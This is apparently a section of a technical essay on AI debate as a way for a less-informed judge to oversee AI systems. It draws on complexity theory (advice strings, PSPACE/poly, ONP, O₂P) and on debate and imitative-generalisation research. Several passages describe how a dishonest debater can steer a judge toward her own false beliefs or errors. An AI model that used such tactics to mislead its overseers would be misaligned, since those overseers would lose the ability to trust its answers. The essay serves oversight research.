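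*Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) discusses the clearest case, hash collisions. A hash function turns strings of any length into short fingerprints, of 160 bits for example. There are more strings than fingerprints, so at least two different strings must share a fingerprint, and such a pair is called a collision. A very short program that prints a collision therefore exists for every hash function, just as a program that prints a proof of Fermat's last theorem existed before anyone could write it. According to Rogaway, a hash function is secure because of "humanity's inability to find a collision, not the computational complexity of printing one".

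His solution was to change the form of the theorems so that they give an explicit method for turning any attack that somebody knows into a collision that they can print. It is useless to prove that if an attack on a system exists, a program that finds collisions exists, because that program exists anyway. A stronger version of the theorem requires only that somebody possess an effective means of attack, such as a sealed device, or a brain that does the task well even if its owner can't explain how.

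Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, showed that the problem extends beyond hash functions. One example is P-256, an elliptic curve widely used for digital signatures and key exchange. The usual attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. With the right table of about 2⁸⁵ stored points, an attack takes only about 2⁸⁶ steps and has a considerable chance of success. The method resembles Hellman's. Preparing the table takes about 2¹⁷⁰ steps. Even if the attacker divided that work among a trillion keys, it would come to about 2¹³⁰ steps per key, more than attacking each key directly.

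Bernstein and Lange stressed that this attack was no threat to users. They objected to the definition, under which P-256 was much weaker than anyone had conjectured. They also distinguished nonuniform algorithms from non-constructive ones. An algorithm is nonuniform if different cases need different preparation, and non-constructive if it is very hard to find. The Logjam table is nonuniform because each prime needs its own, but it could be constructed with a week of computing.

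Koblitz and Menezes (2013), in *Another look at non-uniformity*, argued that the nonuniform model is "unnatural and undesirable" for proofs meant to guide practice. Their survey *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) describes what they consider the most important mistake the model has caused. In 2006 Mihir Bellare published a security proof for NMAC, a method of authenticating messages. The proof used a pair of messages that maximise a certain probability. Such a pair exists, but nobody knows a practical way to find it. Bellare interpreted the theorem by considering only attacks that people could carry out, and concluded that one version of NMAC was secure up to about 2⁴⁴ queries. Koblitz and Menezes replied that he also had to consider attacks that use strings nobody knows how to find, which reduces the guarantee to at most 2²² queries.

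Bellare replied to Koblitz that any theory that uses concrete numbers instead of growth rates is inherently nonuniform, and that he had expected his readers to know this. The survey also quotes Coretti, Dodis and others, who report that most theorists consider nonuniformity the right model of an attacker even though it is "overly conservative". The reasoning is that a system that resists attackers with advice no one could obtain surely resists real attackers too.

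That argument is weaker than it looks, because allowing impossible advice strengthens a security theorem's assumption as well as its conclusion. The theorem has the form "if this problem is hard, then this system is secure", and the problem now has to be hard even for someone with the best possible string. Koblitz and Menezes point out that experience with real attacks gives no evidence for that assumption.

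Overestimating attackers can also lead to bad choices. Bernstein and Lange compare elliptic curves over two number systems, one of size 2²¹⁰ and the other of size 2²¹¹. The smaller one has a real weakness, an explicit attack that takes about 2⁹¹ steps. The standard definition ignores this attack, because a 2⁷⁰-step attack also exists, although finding it would take 2¹⁴⁰ steps. By that definition the larger system is hardly any safer, while every specialist would strongly prefer it. (Referees for three conferences wrote negative reports on Bernstein and Lange's paper. Koblitz and Menezes called its treatment an example of "complacency, arrogance and efforts to suppress alternative viewpoints".)

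In a security proof, the machine with advice is the attacker, so giving it a string that nobody could find errs on the side of caution. In a model of oversight, that machine is the judge, and the conservative assumption is that she has only advice someone could find. A theorem that some advice string would let her judge correctly may assume she has knowledge that nobody has, and an overseer who relied on the theorem would trust her verdicts too much.

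Rogaway's three forms also apply to the pharmacist. The claim that a reference book exists with which she would catch every dangerous prescription is weak. Having the book, or a method for writing it, is more useful. She may also catch dangerous prescriptions reliably even though nobody can write down what she knows. In that case she has effective means, and the evidence has to come from watching her work.

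Bernstein and Lange's proposed repair of the security definition can also be adapted to evaluators. They would count an attack only if a small program can print it with a limited amount of computation. The limit on computation excludes the P-256 table, which a small program could print only after about 2¹⁷⁰ steps. Without the limit on size, the program could simply include the attack in its own code.

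For an evaluator's advice, the same two limits separate facts from stored computation, which P/poly does not distinguish. Facts add to the size of the program that prints the advice, because it has to contain them, while stored computation adds to its running time. The trial list takes a program of about 1,000 bits that finishes at once, and the parity table takes one of about 500 bits that runs for 10¹² steps. A modeller can credit the pharmacist with a fact only if somebody has observed it and she could have learnt it, and with a stored result only if somebody could have done the computation. By this rule, an evaluator could have had the Logjam table as soon as the week of computing was over, but no evaluator can have the table for P-256.

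## Working out what the evaluator can decide between two AI debaters

The pharmacist may own every reference book anyone could have written for her and still lack the time to reason from them. In a debate, two AI systems do the reasoning and she rules on the transcript. Her program and her advice together form the judge's rule, which determines what she reads and how she decides. Starting with a judge who has no advice makes it easiest to see how much debate adds.

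### Debate with a polynomial-time judge

Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, states how many of the 2⁴⁰ combinations of forty medicines are dangerous. The pharmacist can check any single combination, but not a trillion of them. So Alice also states how many of the dangerous combinations contain the first medicine and how many don't, and the pharmacist checks that the two numbers add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two numbers is wrong, and the other debater, Bob, picks it. Alice then splits that group by whether the combination contains the second medicine, and so on. After forty rounds only one combination remains, which Alice has counted as dangerous or safe, and the pharmacist checks it. An honest Alice wins whatever Bob picks, because all her numbers are true. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

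Halving works for any computation that fits in polynomial memory. If memory includes everything that affects a machine's next step, a machine with s bits of memory has at most 2ˢ states, so it either stops within 2ˢ steps or loops forever. Alice claims that the computation ends in "yes" and states the memory contents at its halfway point. Bob picks the half he says is false, and Alice does the same for the midpoint of that half. After s rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check in polynomial time. Every problem in PSPACE therefore has a debate in which optimal play leads to the right verdict.

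Debate cannot decide problems outside PSPACE. If a debate consists of m one-bit moves, a program can find the winner by running through all 2ᵐ possible debates and applying the judge's rule at the end of each. A position where Alice moves is a win for her if at least one of her two moves leads to a win, and a position where Bob moves is a win for her only if both of his do. The search takes exponential time, but it stores only the current line of play and one partial result per move, so it fits in polynomial memory. Debate with a polynomial-time judge and optimal play therefore decides exactly the problems in PSPACE. In their work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues trace the game to a 1981 paper by Chandra and others.

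Both arguments still work if the judge has an advice string a_n, because the string is the same in every line of play. Debate with such a judge therefore decides exactly PSPACE/poly.

### Counting what the judge reads

The forty-round debate still takes time, because the pharmacist has to read every number Alice states. In the paper on PSPACE/poly, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask how little of a debate a judge can read and still decide correctly. They define the debate query complexity of a yes/no function on n bits as the smallest number ℓ such that, in some debate, a judge can reach the right answer by reading at most ℓ bits in total from the question and the transcript. She can choose which bit to read next based on what she has read so far. The definition doesn't limit the length of the transcript or the time she spends thinking.

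The main tool is cross-examination, in which one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single step. For example, the four-gate circuit that tests whether two bits differ should output 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Alice argues for 0, so the computation she writes out has to end in 0.

| Gate | What it computes | True value | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ OR x₂ | 1 | 1 |
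| 2 | x₁ AND x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | NOT gate 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | gate 1 AND gate 3 | 1 | 0 |

Alice's values for gates 3 and 4 follow from what she wrote earlier, but her value for gate 2 does not follow from the question. Every record with a wrong output contains at least one such error, because if every value followed from its gate's inputs, the output would be correct. Bob writes down the gate's number, which takes two bits. The judge reads those two bits, Alice's value for gate 2 and the gate's two inputs. Since 1 AND 0 is not 1, she rules for Bob. If Alice's record were correct and ended in 0, Bob would have no wrong gate to point to, and Alice would win.

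The judge has read five bits, which is log₂ 4 + 3. In general, cross-examination takes at most log₂(circuit size) + 3 queries. Five queries are excessive for a two-bit question, but a circuit with 1,048,576 gates needs at most 23. Shallow circuits allow another method, in which the debaters take turns choosing which wire to follow from the output back to the question. The judge reads the whole path and then one bit of the question, so the number of queries is the number of layers plus one.

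If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge also needs at least log₂ n queries. Each bit she reads can lead to at most two next positions, so across all possible runs, ℓ queries can reach at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(ℓ−1) = 2^ℓ − 1 positions, and these must include all n bits. A judge who flips coins and may err a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 queries.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit question takes only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. But 20, the base-2 logarithm of a million, is the minimum when every bit of the question matters. The upper bound depends on the judge's rule. If the rule takes a circuit of n² gates for an n-bit question, the upper bound for a million bits is 43 queries, which is still very few.

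Because of the size bound, a proof that a function needs at least log₂ n + 6 queries in a debate would also show that every circuit for it has at least 8n gates. When the paper appeared in February 2026, that would have been a record for a problem in NP, where the best bound was about 5n. It would no longer be a record, because the November 2026 bound for deciding whether all entries in a list differ grows faster than any constant multiple of n.

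### The judge's rule as an answer table

The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is that the problems in PSPACE/poly are exactly those whose debate query complexity is at most a constant multiple of log n.

One half of the proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own computation. A problem in PSPACE/poly has a debate of polynomial length, and the judge's program and advice can be combined into a circuit of polynomial size. After the debate, Alice writes out every gate of that circuit, giving a full record of how the judge would reach her verdict. Bob points to one gate, and a new judge checks only that gate, which takes at most 3 log₂ n + 3 queries if the circuit has n³ gates.

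The other half uses advice. It starts from a judge who makes few queries and whose rule for one question length may be unrelated to her rule for the next. There may be no program that computes where she looks. But because she reads so little, her entire rule for each length fits in a table, which can serve as the advice.

Suppose the judge makes 20 queries about a question of a million bits. The table has one entry for the first position she reads, two for the second (depending on whether the first bit was 0 or 1), four for the third, and so on up to 2¹⁹ for the last, for a total of 1,048,575 entries. The debaters can skip any round that the judge never reads, with each imagining some reply from the other and carrying on from there, so the debate has at most 2²⁰ rounds of two bits each. The question and the transcript together have at most 3,097,152 positions, so each entry needs 22 bits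 to specify a position. With one more bit for the verdict at each of the 2²⁰ possible endings, the table takes 24,117,226 bits, or about three megabytes.

Each additional query roughly doubles the table. When the number of queries is a constant multiple of log n, the table has polynomial length, so it qualifies as advice. A polynomial-time machine can follow it, and the problem is in PSPACE/poly.

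Query complexity therefore measures what the judge reads during the debate, but not what she has to know beforehand. In cross-examination, she must know what type of gate Bob has pointed to and where its wires come from, but the definition doesn't count this knowledge. If a circuit with a million gates follows no pattern, its wiring takes about 45 million bits to write down, although she reads only 23 bits. The circuit can also contain facts. In the recoded halting problem, for example, a constant in the circuit can encode whether program n halts, so the debaters never have to argue about it.

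### Facts that only the debaters know

These theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and know the judge's rule. The first assumption is necessary even in the medicine example. A hundred medicines have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and counting them at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. If Bob cannot count them, he may be unable to tell which half of Alice's total is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the assumption of unlimited computing power too strong, but protocols for debaters with limited computing power work for fewer problems. Li and colleagues add that the guarantee for prover-estimator debate is also weaker in another way. The honest debater has a winning reply to every dishonest strategy, but the reply may depend on that strategy. In Li and colleagues' own protocol, the honest debater can play the same way against everyone.

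The second assumption affects what counts as a right answer. Suppose the pharmacist wrongly believes one of the 2⁴⁰ combinations is safe. If Alice gives the true total, Bob can keep picking the part that contains this combination. In the last round Alice says it is dangerous, the pharmacist disagrees, and Alice loses. Her best strategy is to state the total the pharmacist would reach if she checked every combination herself, mistakenly counting that one as safe.

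Such gaps may be common if, as Lechner and colleagues argue, AI systems surpass people mainly by learning facts that people lack. We then need to know whether a debate can make the evaluator's verdict reflect those facts.

Let D be a complete description of the judge and the debate for questions of one length, including the judge's program, her advice and the number of rounds. By definition, Alice wins on question q under optimal play exactly when she has a first move such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a further move, and so on, until the judge described by D accepts the transcript. This condition depends on q and D, but not on anything else the debaters know.

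Suppose someone flips a coin and shows it to both debaters but not to the judge, who has to decide whether it landed heads. The debaters can write any string, true or false, so their possible moves are the same whichever way the coin landed, and the judge reacts to a given transcript the same way in either case. If one debater has a winning strategy when the coin shows heads, the same strategy wins for that debater when it shows tails. Optimal play therefore gives the same verdict in both cases, and that verdict is wrong in one of them. Irving and colleagues make this point when they write that a debate about a single coin is useless if nobody ever reveals it.

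With many coins, the argument gives a lower bound on the length of D. The trial list, for example, records the coin flips that assigned 1,000 patients to the drug or the placebo. Suppose debates before judge D give the right answer for every patient. Then a program that contains D can print the list without any debaters. For each patient number, it searches all possible debates to find the winner, as in the proof about PSPACE. This may take far longer than the age of the universe, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on running time.

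The program is as long as D, plus a fixed number of bits for the search procedure and a few more to state how many patients there are. But fewer than one in a million such lists has a program shorter than 980 bits. So D almost certainly has at least 980 bits, minus those used for the search procedure and the number of patients. In general, a judge who settles k coin flips through debate needs a description of about k bits, which is as long as the list itself.

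Allowing a few errors makes little difference. If the judge may be wrong about 10% of the patients, we can specify which verdicts to reverse in at most 469 bits, so her description still needs about 531 bits. Longer debates and more powerful debaters don't help either, since they mainly affect how long the search takes.

The parity table is also 1,000 bits long, but the judge can check its entries with Alice's help. Alice states the record number with code i to settle whether it is odd. The judge runs the hospital's coding function f on it once, confirms that the result is i, and looks at the last digit. Describing this check takes only the 400-bit code for f and a short procedure, which are enough for all 10¹² codes. Alice's answer saves the judge 11.6 days of computing, but no answer from her can replace a coin flip that the judge never saw.

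Debate expands the class of problems the judge can decide from P/poly to PSPACE/poly, while the limit on advice stays the same. Here the model does separate limited reasoning from missing knowledge, provided that "knowledge" means facts that nobody can derive from a shorter description.

Few real facts are as isolated as coin flips. A false claim about the liver enzyme might conflict with the patient's blood tests or with chemistry that the pharmacist knows, and an honest debater can point out the conflict. The argument applies only to what her advice and the question leave undetermined. It also assumes optimal play. The truth may be easier for real AI systems to defend, or they may have learnt to be honest, and then the verdict can give her new information. But her confidence in the verdict then has to rest on evidence about these particular systems, because the rules of the game don't guarantee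 that it is correct.

### Letting the judge look at the world

The bound disappears if the judge can check something outside the debate. When Alice and Bob disagree about patient 417, the judge can open that patient's record. The one-line rule "open the disputed record" then lets her settle all 1,000 questions.

The judge can also settle a question about the whole list by checking one record. Suppose the judge wants to know whether an odd number of patients received the drug. Alice says whether the number is odd or even in each half of the list, Bob picks the half he disputes, and after ten rounds a single patient remains. Without the debate, the judge would have to open all 1,000 records. Debate query complexity describes this situation if we treat the trial list as the question. The judge can then read true bits directly, and needs at most two of them with cross-examination.

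Irving and colleagues tested this idea with pictures of handwritten digits, using debaters who knew more than the judge in place of debaters who think better. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels. When it saw six random nonzero pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. An honest player and a liar then each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not alter. With six pixels in total, the honest player won 88.9% of the debates. With four, the judge's accuracy was 48.2% on random pixels, and the honest player won 85.2% of the debates. In these debates, the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest player won only 74.4% of debates with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

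A debater may not even have to use the opportunity to reveal something. In an informal game with people, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each could show the judge one pixel. Alice could say that a certain pixel was green without showing it. If this was false, Bob could win by revealing that pixel, so by not revealing it he effectively admitted that the claim was true.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, prove how much debaters have to reveal when revealing information is all they can do. In their model, called feature debate, both debaters see the whole world, and each argument states the value of one feature of it. The judge can test one feature per debate, which is enough to deter lies because the opponent can point out a lie and the judge can penalise it. If each debater makes N arguments and the answer depends on at most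 N features, optimal play leads to the truth, since either debater alone can reveal every relevant feature. With N + 1 relevant features, the verdict can be as wrong as possible.

The bad cases include questions like the pharmacist's, where a prescription is safe only if all 55 pairs are safe. An honest debater defending a safe prescription has to go through all 55, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. Another bad case is the question of whether an odd number of features equal 1. If both values of each feature are equally likely, the judge's estimate stays at one half until the last feature is known.

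This is the question about the trial list that the judge could settle with ten rounds and one look. The difference is that Alice could make a claim about half the list at once, whereas debaters in the feature model can only state single features. Kovařík and Carey suggest that high-level claims that a debater stays committed to are critical to the success of debate. A judge who can look at the world therefore benefits much more if the debaters can also summarise it.

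In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025), facts reach the judge less directly. A politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have more often coincided with rising or falling productivity. Two economists argue for opposite answers, and each must submit four historical examples, which the politician checks. One side has 32 genuine examples and the other has eight. Both can easily find four, so the politician can't tell from the examples which side has more.

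The solution is to announce an arbitrary ranking of all possible sets of four examples and choose whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets, while the one with eight can form only 70. If the ranking is random, the side with less evidence has a 70 in 36,030 chance, or about 0.2%, of having the top set. The politician therefore learns something about all forty examples by checking eight. This works only because an economist cannot submit an example that doesn't exist, whereas the debaters in the coin-flip argument can. Good rules can also be hard to find. Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete.

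### Debaters who have to learn the judge's rule

So far the debaters have known how the judge decides. In the model of Lechner and colleagues, they know only a set of possible judges and have to learn from her verdicts which one they face. In each round, a question arrives, one debater proposes an answer and argues for it, the other responds, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters see the verdict but never the true answer. Lechner and colleagues count how often the proposed answer is wrong.

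One construction shows why occasional wrong verdicts do so much damage. The debaters face the same yes/no question repeatedly and can choose from 100 arguments. Exactly one argument convinces the judge if the answer is yes, and none does if the answer is no. The debaters cooperate to find out the answer and can try two arguments per round.

If the judge is always right, the debaters have tried all 100 arguments after 50 rounds. If they alternate between proposing yes and no until then, they make at most 25 mistakes. If the judge can be wrong ten times, and the errors fall where they do most harm, the convincing argument fails the first ten times the debaters use it. They therefore have to see an argument fail eleven times to rule it out, and trying all 100 arguments eleven times takes 550 rounds. If they alternate for that long, they make 275 mistakes.

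Here d, the number of mistakes with a perfect judge, is 25, and k, the number of wrong verdicts, is ten. The same construction with 4d arguments gives the paper's general bound, which is on the order of dk mistakes. Lechner and colleagues also give a strategy that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average in any such problem. It runs 4k copies of the learning method, proposes the majority answer, and passes each verdict to only one copy, so the wrong verdicts can affect at most k copies.

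Ordinary online learning, in which the learner is told an answer after every guess, tolerates errors much better than debate does. If k of those answers are wrong, the learner makes about k mistakes plus a term that grows with the square root of k, so over time its error rate approaches the rate of wrong answers. In debate, the error rate may never approach that level. These are worst cases, and random errors may do less harm.

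The paper also argues that rivalry between debaters can slow learning. In one example, the verdict on a certain question reveals the right answer whatever the debaters say. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, whereas rivals can be wrong half the time, even if each minimises its worst-case regret (roughly, the losses it could have avoided). This is weaker evidence against rivalry than it sounds, because the failing debater ignores the informative verdicts and keeps guessing at random. Guessing still minimises worst-case regret only because other questions could force losses just as large. A debater that also learnt from informative verdicts would meet the same standard and avoid the mistakes.

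The model has the same limit as the oracle models, because the judge's own rule defines the true answer. The debaters can learn what her rule implies, including consequences she could never have worked out, but they can't learn a fact the rule doesn't reflect, such as the antibiotic's effect on the enzyme.

Whether the pharmacist's ignorance counts as error therefore depends on which judge the modeller takes as correct. If it is the actual pharmacist, who approves the antibiotic every time, her verdicts contain no errors, and the debaters learn to call the combination safe. If it is a pharmacist who knows about the enzyme, every such approval is a wrong verdict, so the number k and the bound of 16kd rise with each new prescription for the two drugs.

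## Deciding who writes the advice and who can read it

An advice string is true by definition, but some of a pharmacist's beliefs are false. Suppose her library holds one bit for each of the 523,776 pairs in a catalogue of 1,024 drugs, and the only wrong bit marks the antibiotic and the blood thinner as safe together. She looks up 55 pairs to review a prescription of eleven medicines, so about one in 9,500 random prescriptions of that size includes the mislabelled pair. If the other 54 pairs in such a prescription are safe, she approves it when she should reject it.

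In the model, her library is good advice for a different problem from drug safety, one in which this combination counts as safe. Every theorem about debate with advice holds for that problem too. A modeller who wants to represent her mistakes therefore has to add them to the model. If an AI system offers to correct or extend her library, the modeller also has to specify why she should believe what it writes.

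### Tolerating false beliefs

Random errors do little harm. If the pharmacist gives a wrong answer one time in ten, independently each time, the majority of eleven answers to the same question is wrong only about three times in 10,000. But a false entry in her library produces the same wrong answer all eleven times. Bob can also steer a debate towards it, as he did when the pharmacist was wrong about one of the 2⁴⁰ combinations.

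One way to make debate tolerate such errors is to let Bob overrule some of the pharmacist's answers. The protocol assumes that she is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, under some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of questions under μ. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he may replace the pharmacist's answer with any answer. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that no set of errors within this limit could overturn.

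Suppose ε is 0.1% and all pairs in the catalogue count equally, so Bob may overrule 523 answers. Alice claims that at least 31,000 pairs are dangerous. If the pharmacist's library lists 40,000, Bob can reduce the count only to 39,477, and Alice wins. If it lists 31,200, he can reduce the count to 30,677, and Alice loses even if her claim is true, so a verdict for Bob may mean only that her evidence was weak. A verdict for Alice is reliable, because Bob could have overruled every wrong answer in the library.

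The protocol works badly for the pharmacist's usual question. The 55 pairs on a prescription make up about 0.01% of the catalogue, so Bob may overrule all of them, and Alice cannot establish from those answers that the prescription is safe. She would need many other questions that bear on the same pairs. The same problem arises whenever the facts relevant to one question are a tiny share of all facts.

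If μ instead covers only the pairs that come up in debates about this prescription, 0.1% of the 55 pairs is less than one, so Bob can't overrule anything. But then the assumption about the pharmacist's errors becomes much harder to believe. She may be wrong on only 1% of the questions that pharmacists normally receive, and trained debaters may steer her towards those questions. Researchers can observe which questions trained debaters ask her, but they may not know the distribution of normal questions.

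Bob's rule also has to cover every possible question, so it is far too long to write down. The protocol replaces it with a saved copy of Bob from before the debate. When a question comes up, the judge asks the copy whether to mark it, then resets the copy so that its answers cannot depend on one another. To enforce the limit, the judge draws random questions from μ and counts the marks. With a limit of 1% and a sample of 10,000 questions, about 100 marks would be acceptable, and a copy that marks 2% of questions would make about 200. But the copy has to work out in advance which of the pharmacist's answers will matter.

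Nobody knows the right value of ε either. Researchers could give a sample of questions to a team of specialists with plenty of time and compare their answers with the pharmacist's, but this would only reveal errors that the specialists don't share. They could also raise ε until debates stop producing useful results and then lower it slightly, but that would set ε by convenience, regardless of the pharmacist's true error rate.

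### Checking a book before anyone asks a question

Suppose an AI system writes the pharmacist a reference book for all questions of length n, and she has no reason to trust it. Goldreich and Meir (2014), in *Input-Oblivious Proof Systems and a Uniform Complexity Perspective on P/poly*, consider what remains of P/poly if a polynomial-time machine must be able to verify the advice but need not be able to compute it.

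In 2009, Fortnow, Santhanam and Williams, in *Fixed-Polynomial Size Circuit Bounds*, defined a class of this kind, called oblivious NP or ONP. A problem is in ONP if it has a polynomial-time checker V that meets two conditions:

- For every length n, there is one string w_n of polynomial length that makes V accept every question of that length whose answer is yes.
- No string at all makes V accept a question whose answer is no.

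NP has the same second condition, but its witness can depend on the question. In ONP, the honest author must write w_n without knowing the question. A dishonest author may know the question but still cannot make the checker accept when the correct answer is no.

For example, suppose a medication chart counts as dangerous if it contains a pair of drugs whose danger follows from enzyme rules the pharmacist already knows. The book lists every such pair with its derivation. With 30,000 pairs and 2,000 bits per derivation, it takes 60 million bits. When a chart arrives, she looks up its pairs and checks any derivation she finds. A fake derivation fails the check, so she never rejects a safe chart, whatever the book contains. But an author who leaves out a page can make her approve a dangerous chart, because ONP rules out only false yes answers, and here yes means "dangerous".

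To guard against missing pages, the book would have to prove that patient files are safe. Suppose that at most n² files of length n are dangerous, and that every safe file has a short proof that it is safe. Goldreich and Meir ask whether one book of polynomial length can then certify all the safe files, and they leave the question open. They note that the answer is no for some such problems if everyone has access to a random oracle.

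Gajulapalli, Li and Volkovich (2025) give a partial answer in *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited*. If a fast program can produce a short list of suspects that includes every dangerous file, one book is enough. Any file outside the list is safe, so the book needs safety proofs only for the harmless suspects. In a pharmacy, the program would be a crude screening rule that raises many false alarms but never misses a danger.

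Fortnow and colleagues proved that ONP equals NP exactly when every problem in NP has polynomial-size circuits. If satisfiability has such circuits, the circuit can serve as the book, because the pharmacist can use it to find an assignment and then check that assignment. So if short books exist for the hardest problems in NP, an untrusted author can supply them. Goldreich and Meir point out that the argument may fail for easier problems in NP, where nobody knows how to turn a circuit that decides the problem into one that finds witnesses.

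Nobody has proved that untrusted books help with any problem outside P, but they do if some problem has checkable witnesses of length 2^(kn), for some constant k, and cannot be solved in time 2^(dn) for any constant d. A plausible example is a puzzle described by Gajulapalli and colleagues, which asks whether an n by m grid can be coloured with c colours so that no square has four corners of the same colour. Each question is written as n ones, a zero, m ones, another zero and c ones. Only 4,656 such questions are 100 symbols long, so a book could contain a colouring for every solvable one, and anybody could check the colourings. No fast method for finding them is known, even one that uses random coin flips.

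A long book is of little use to a reader with five minutes, even if she can find the right page with an index. Goldreich and Meir therefore also study books in a format that lets her check an answer by reading a constant number of bits, chosen partly at random. They prove that this format works for every problem in NP that has only polynomially many questions of each length whose answer is yes. Whether it works for every problem in ONP is open.

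An author can prove more in conversation than on paper. In the interactive version, OIP, the checker has two parts. The first part questions the author when both know only the length n, and it keeps a record. The second part receives the question and the record, with no further contact with the author. An honest author has to make the second part accept each yes question with probability at least 2/3, and no author may make it accept a no question with probability above 1/3. Goldreich and Meir prove that

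OIP = IP ∩ P/poly = PSPACE ∩ P/poly.

OIP includes all these problems because the author can send a circuit and then prove that it answers all 2ⁿ questions correctly. A machine with polynomial memory could test this claim by going through the questions one at a time, so Shamir's theorem provides an interactive proof of it. If the proof succeeds, the first part of the checker records the circuit, and otherwise it records a circuit that always answers no. In a hospital, a committee could examine the AI system once, and every pharmacist could then use the approved book in her five minutes.

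Shamir's proof fails if the right answers depend on human judgment that nobody can write as code. A debate would avoid this problem. Bob names one question that he claims the book gets wrong, and he and Alice debate it before the committee. Under optimal play, the book is accepted only if all its answers agree with the committee's judgment.

### Two rival books

Advice can be correct even when there is no short proof that it is. Suppose a hospital wants the timetable for n daily medication rounds that minimizes patients' total waiting time, and staff will later ask about its details, such as whether round 17 comes before noon. Anyone can add up the waiting time in a given timetable, but there may be no short proof that the timetable is the best one. A single untrusted author could therefore submit the second-best timetable without being caught.

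With two rival authors, the hospital can score both timetables and use the better one. If either author has submitted the best timetable, all later answers are right, whatever the other author submitted. (If several timetables tie for best, the hospital can use the first in alphabetical order.)

*Oblivious Symmetric Alternation* (Chakaravarthy and Roy, 2006) introduced O₂P, the class of problems that rivals can settle in this way. For each question length n, there must be a string y* for the yes side and a string z* for the no side. If the answer to a question is yes, the checker accepts it with y*, whatever the no side has written. If the answer is no, the checker rejects it with z*, whatever the yes side has written. Both sides write before they know the question, whereas in debate Alice and Bob can tailor every move to the question and to each other's moves.

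O₂P contains ONP and BPP. It lies inside P/poly because the two honest strings together can serve as ordinary advice. Chakaravarthy and Roy also strengthened Karp and Lipton's theorem by showing that if every problem in NP has polynomial-size circuits, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to O₂P.

Gajulapalli and colleagues show that rival authors can supply a great deal of stored computation. For every fixed power k, they define a problem in O₂P that no circuits of size nᵏ can solve. Some pattern of answers comes from no circuit of that size, by a counting argument like the one for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. Two rivals can make a checker settle on one particular such pattern without seeing the question, because the pattern depends only on the question's length.

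None of these methods can settle an isolated fact. In ONP, the checker V alone determines the right answers, because the answer to a question is yes exactly when some string makes V accept it. The argument about coin flips in debate therefore applies to ONP, and also to O₂P and OIP. To settle the coin flips for 1,000 trial patients, the checker must already contain nearly all of the results.

The parity table, by contrast, is easy to check if the author supplies the 40-bit record number behind each of the 1,000 codes. This book is forty times as long as the table, but the reader doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it. Advice she can verify therefore consists almost entirely of stored computation, which she could in principle have done herself from what she already knows. If nothing the pharmacist knows implies that the antibiotic slows the enzyme, no book can prove it to her, and she needs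 a laboratory result or a source she trusts.

### Searching for the most useful background text

Past cases can support a claim even without a proof. Imitative generalisation, an idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, uses such cases to choose a background text for people to rely on. It addresses a weakness of neural networks, which may learn the wrong pattern from their training data. If every husky in a set of labelled photographs stands on snow, a network may learn to recognise snow and then fail on a husky in a field. A person who had read "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" would not make this mistake.

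For each candidate text z, people judge how plausible z is, and they predict the outcomes of past cases on the assumption that z is true. The score of z is

log Prior(z) + the sum over past cases of log P(y | x, z),

where Prior(z) is the plausibility and P(y | x, z) is the probability they give to the actual outcome y of case x. AI models learn to imitate both kinds of judgment, so the search can cover far more texts and cases than people could read. People then use the highest-scoring text to answer new questions, and a model learns to imitate those answers.

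Suppose the pharmacist has 20 past cases. Ten patients took both the antibiotic and the blood thinner, and all ten bled. The other ten took only one of the drugs, and none of them bled. By coincidence, the ten who bled all attended the north clinic, and the other ten all attended the south clinic. The table below compares three texts, with logarithms in base 2.

| Background text | Plausibility | Probability given to each actual outcome | Score |
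|---|---|---|---|
| The antibiotic slows the enzyme that clears the blood thinner | 1/100 | 0.9 | −9.7 |
| Something at the north clinic makes patients bleed | 1/10,000 | 0.9 | −16.3 |
| Bleeding is a matter of chance | 1/2 | 0.5 | −21.0 |

The first two texts fit the cases equally well, so a human chooses between them by judging which is more plausible. The choice matters when a patient at the south clinic takes both drugs, because only the first text predicts bleeding.

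The winning text resembles an advice string because it is fixed before the new question arrives and is the same for every question. Unlike a book in ONP, it can contain the fact about the enzyme, since it needs only evidence in its favour. This weaker test also lets falsehoods through. If none of the 20 patients was a child, a text that adds "the combination is safe for children" fits the cases just as well. If people give the addition an even chance of being true, it lowers the score by only 1. Rare exceptions are a problem, as they are for a learner with labelled examples, because past cases seldom include them.

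Critics have objected that people are bad at judging plausibility, particularly for a long text that makes many connected claims. The usual reply is that people can get help from AI systems, and can adopt a network's own assumptions if they consider them better than theirs. This reply is fair, but it depends on the help being honest, and getting honest help from AI systems is the problem that debate was meant to solve.

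Another difficulty is that a text containing everything a large network has learnt might have to be about as long as the network's list of parameters. Nobody could read it all, though two debaters could quote the few passages that matter to a question. Part of the text could also be a neural network with labels that describe what its components detect. But a false label, such as "husky detector" on a component that detects snow, fits the photographs as well as a true one. To catch the mistake, people would have to notice that the component doesn't respond to ears or fur. *notes on learning the prior* treats Christiano's idea as an instructive exercise, not a complete plan for alignment.

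### Advice that the AI system cannot see

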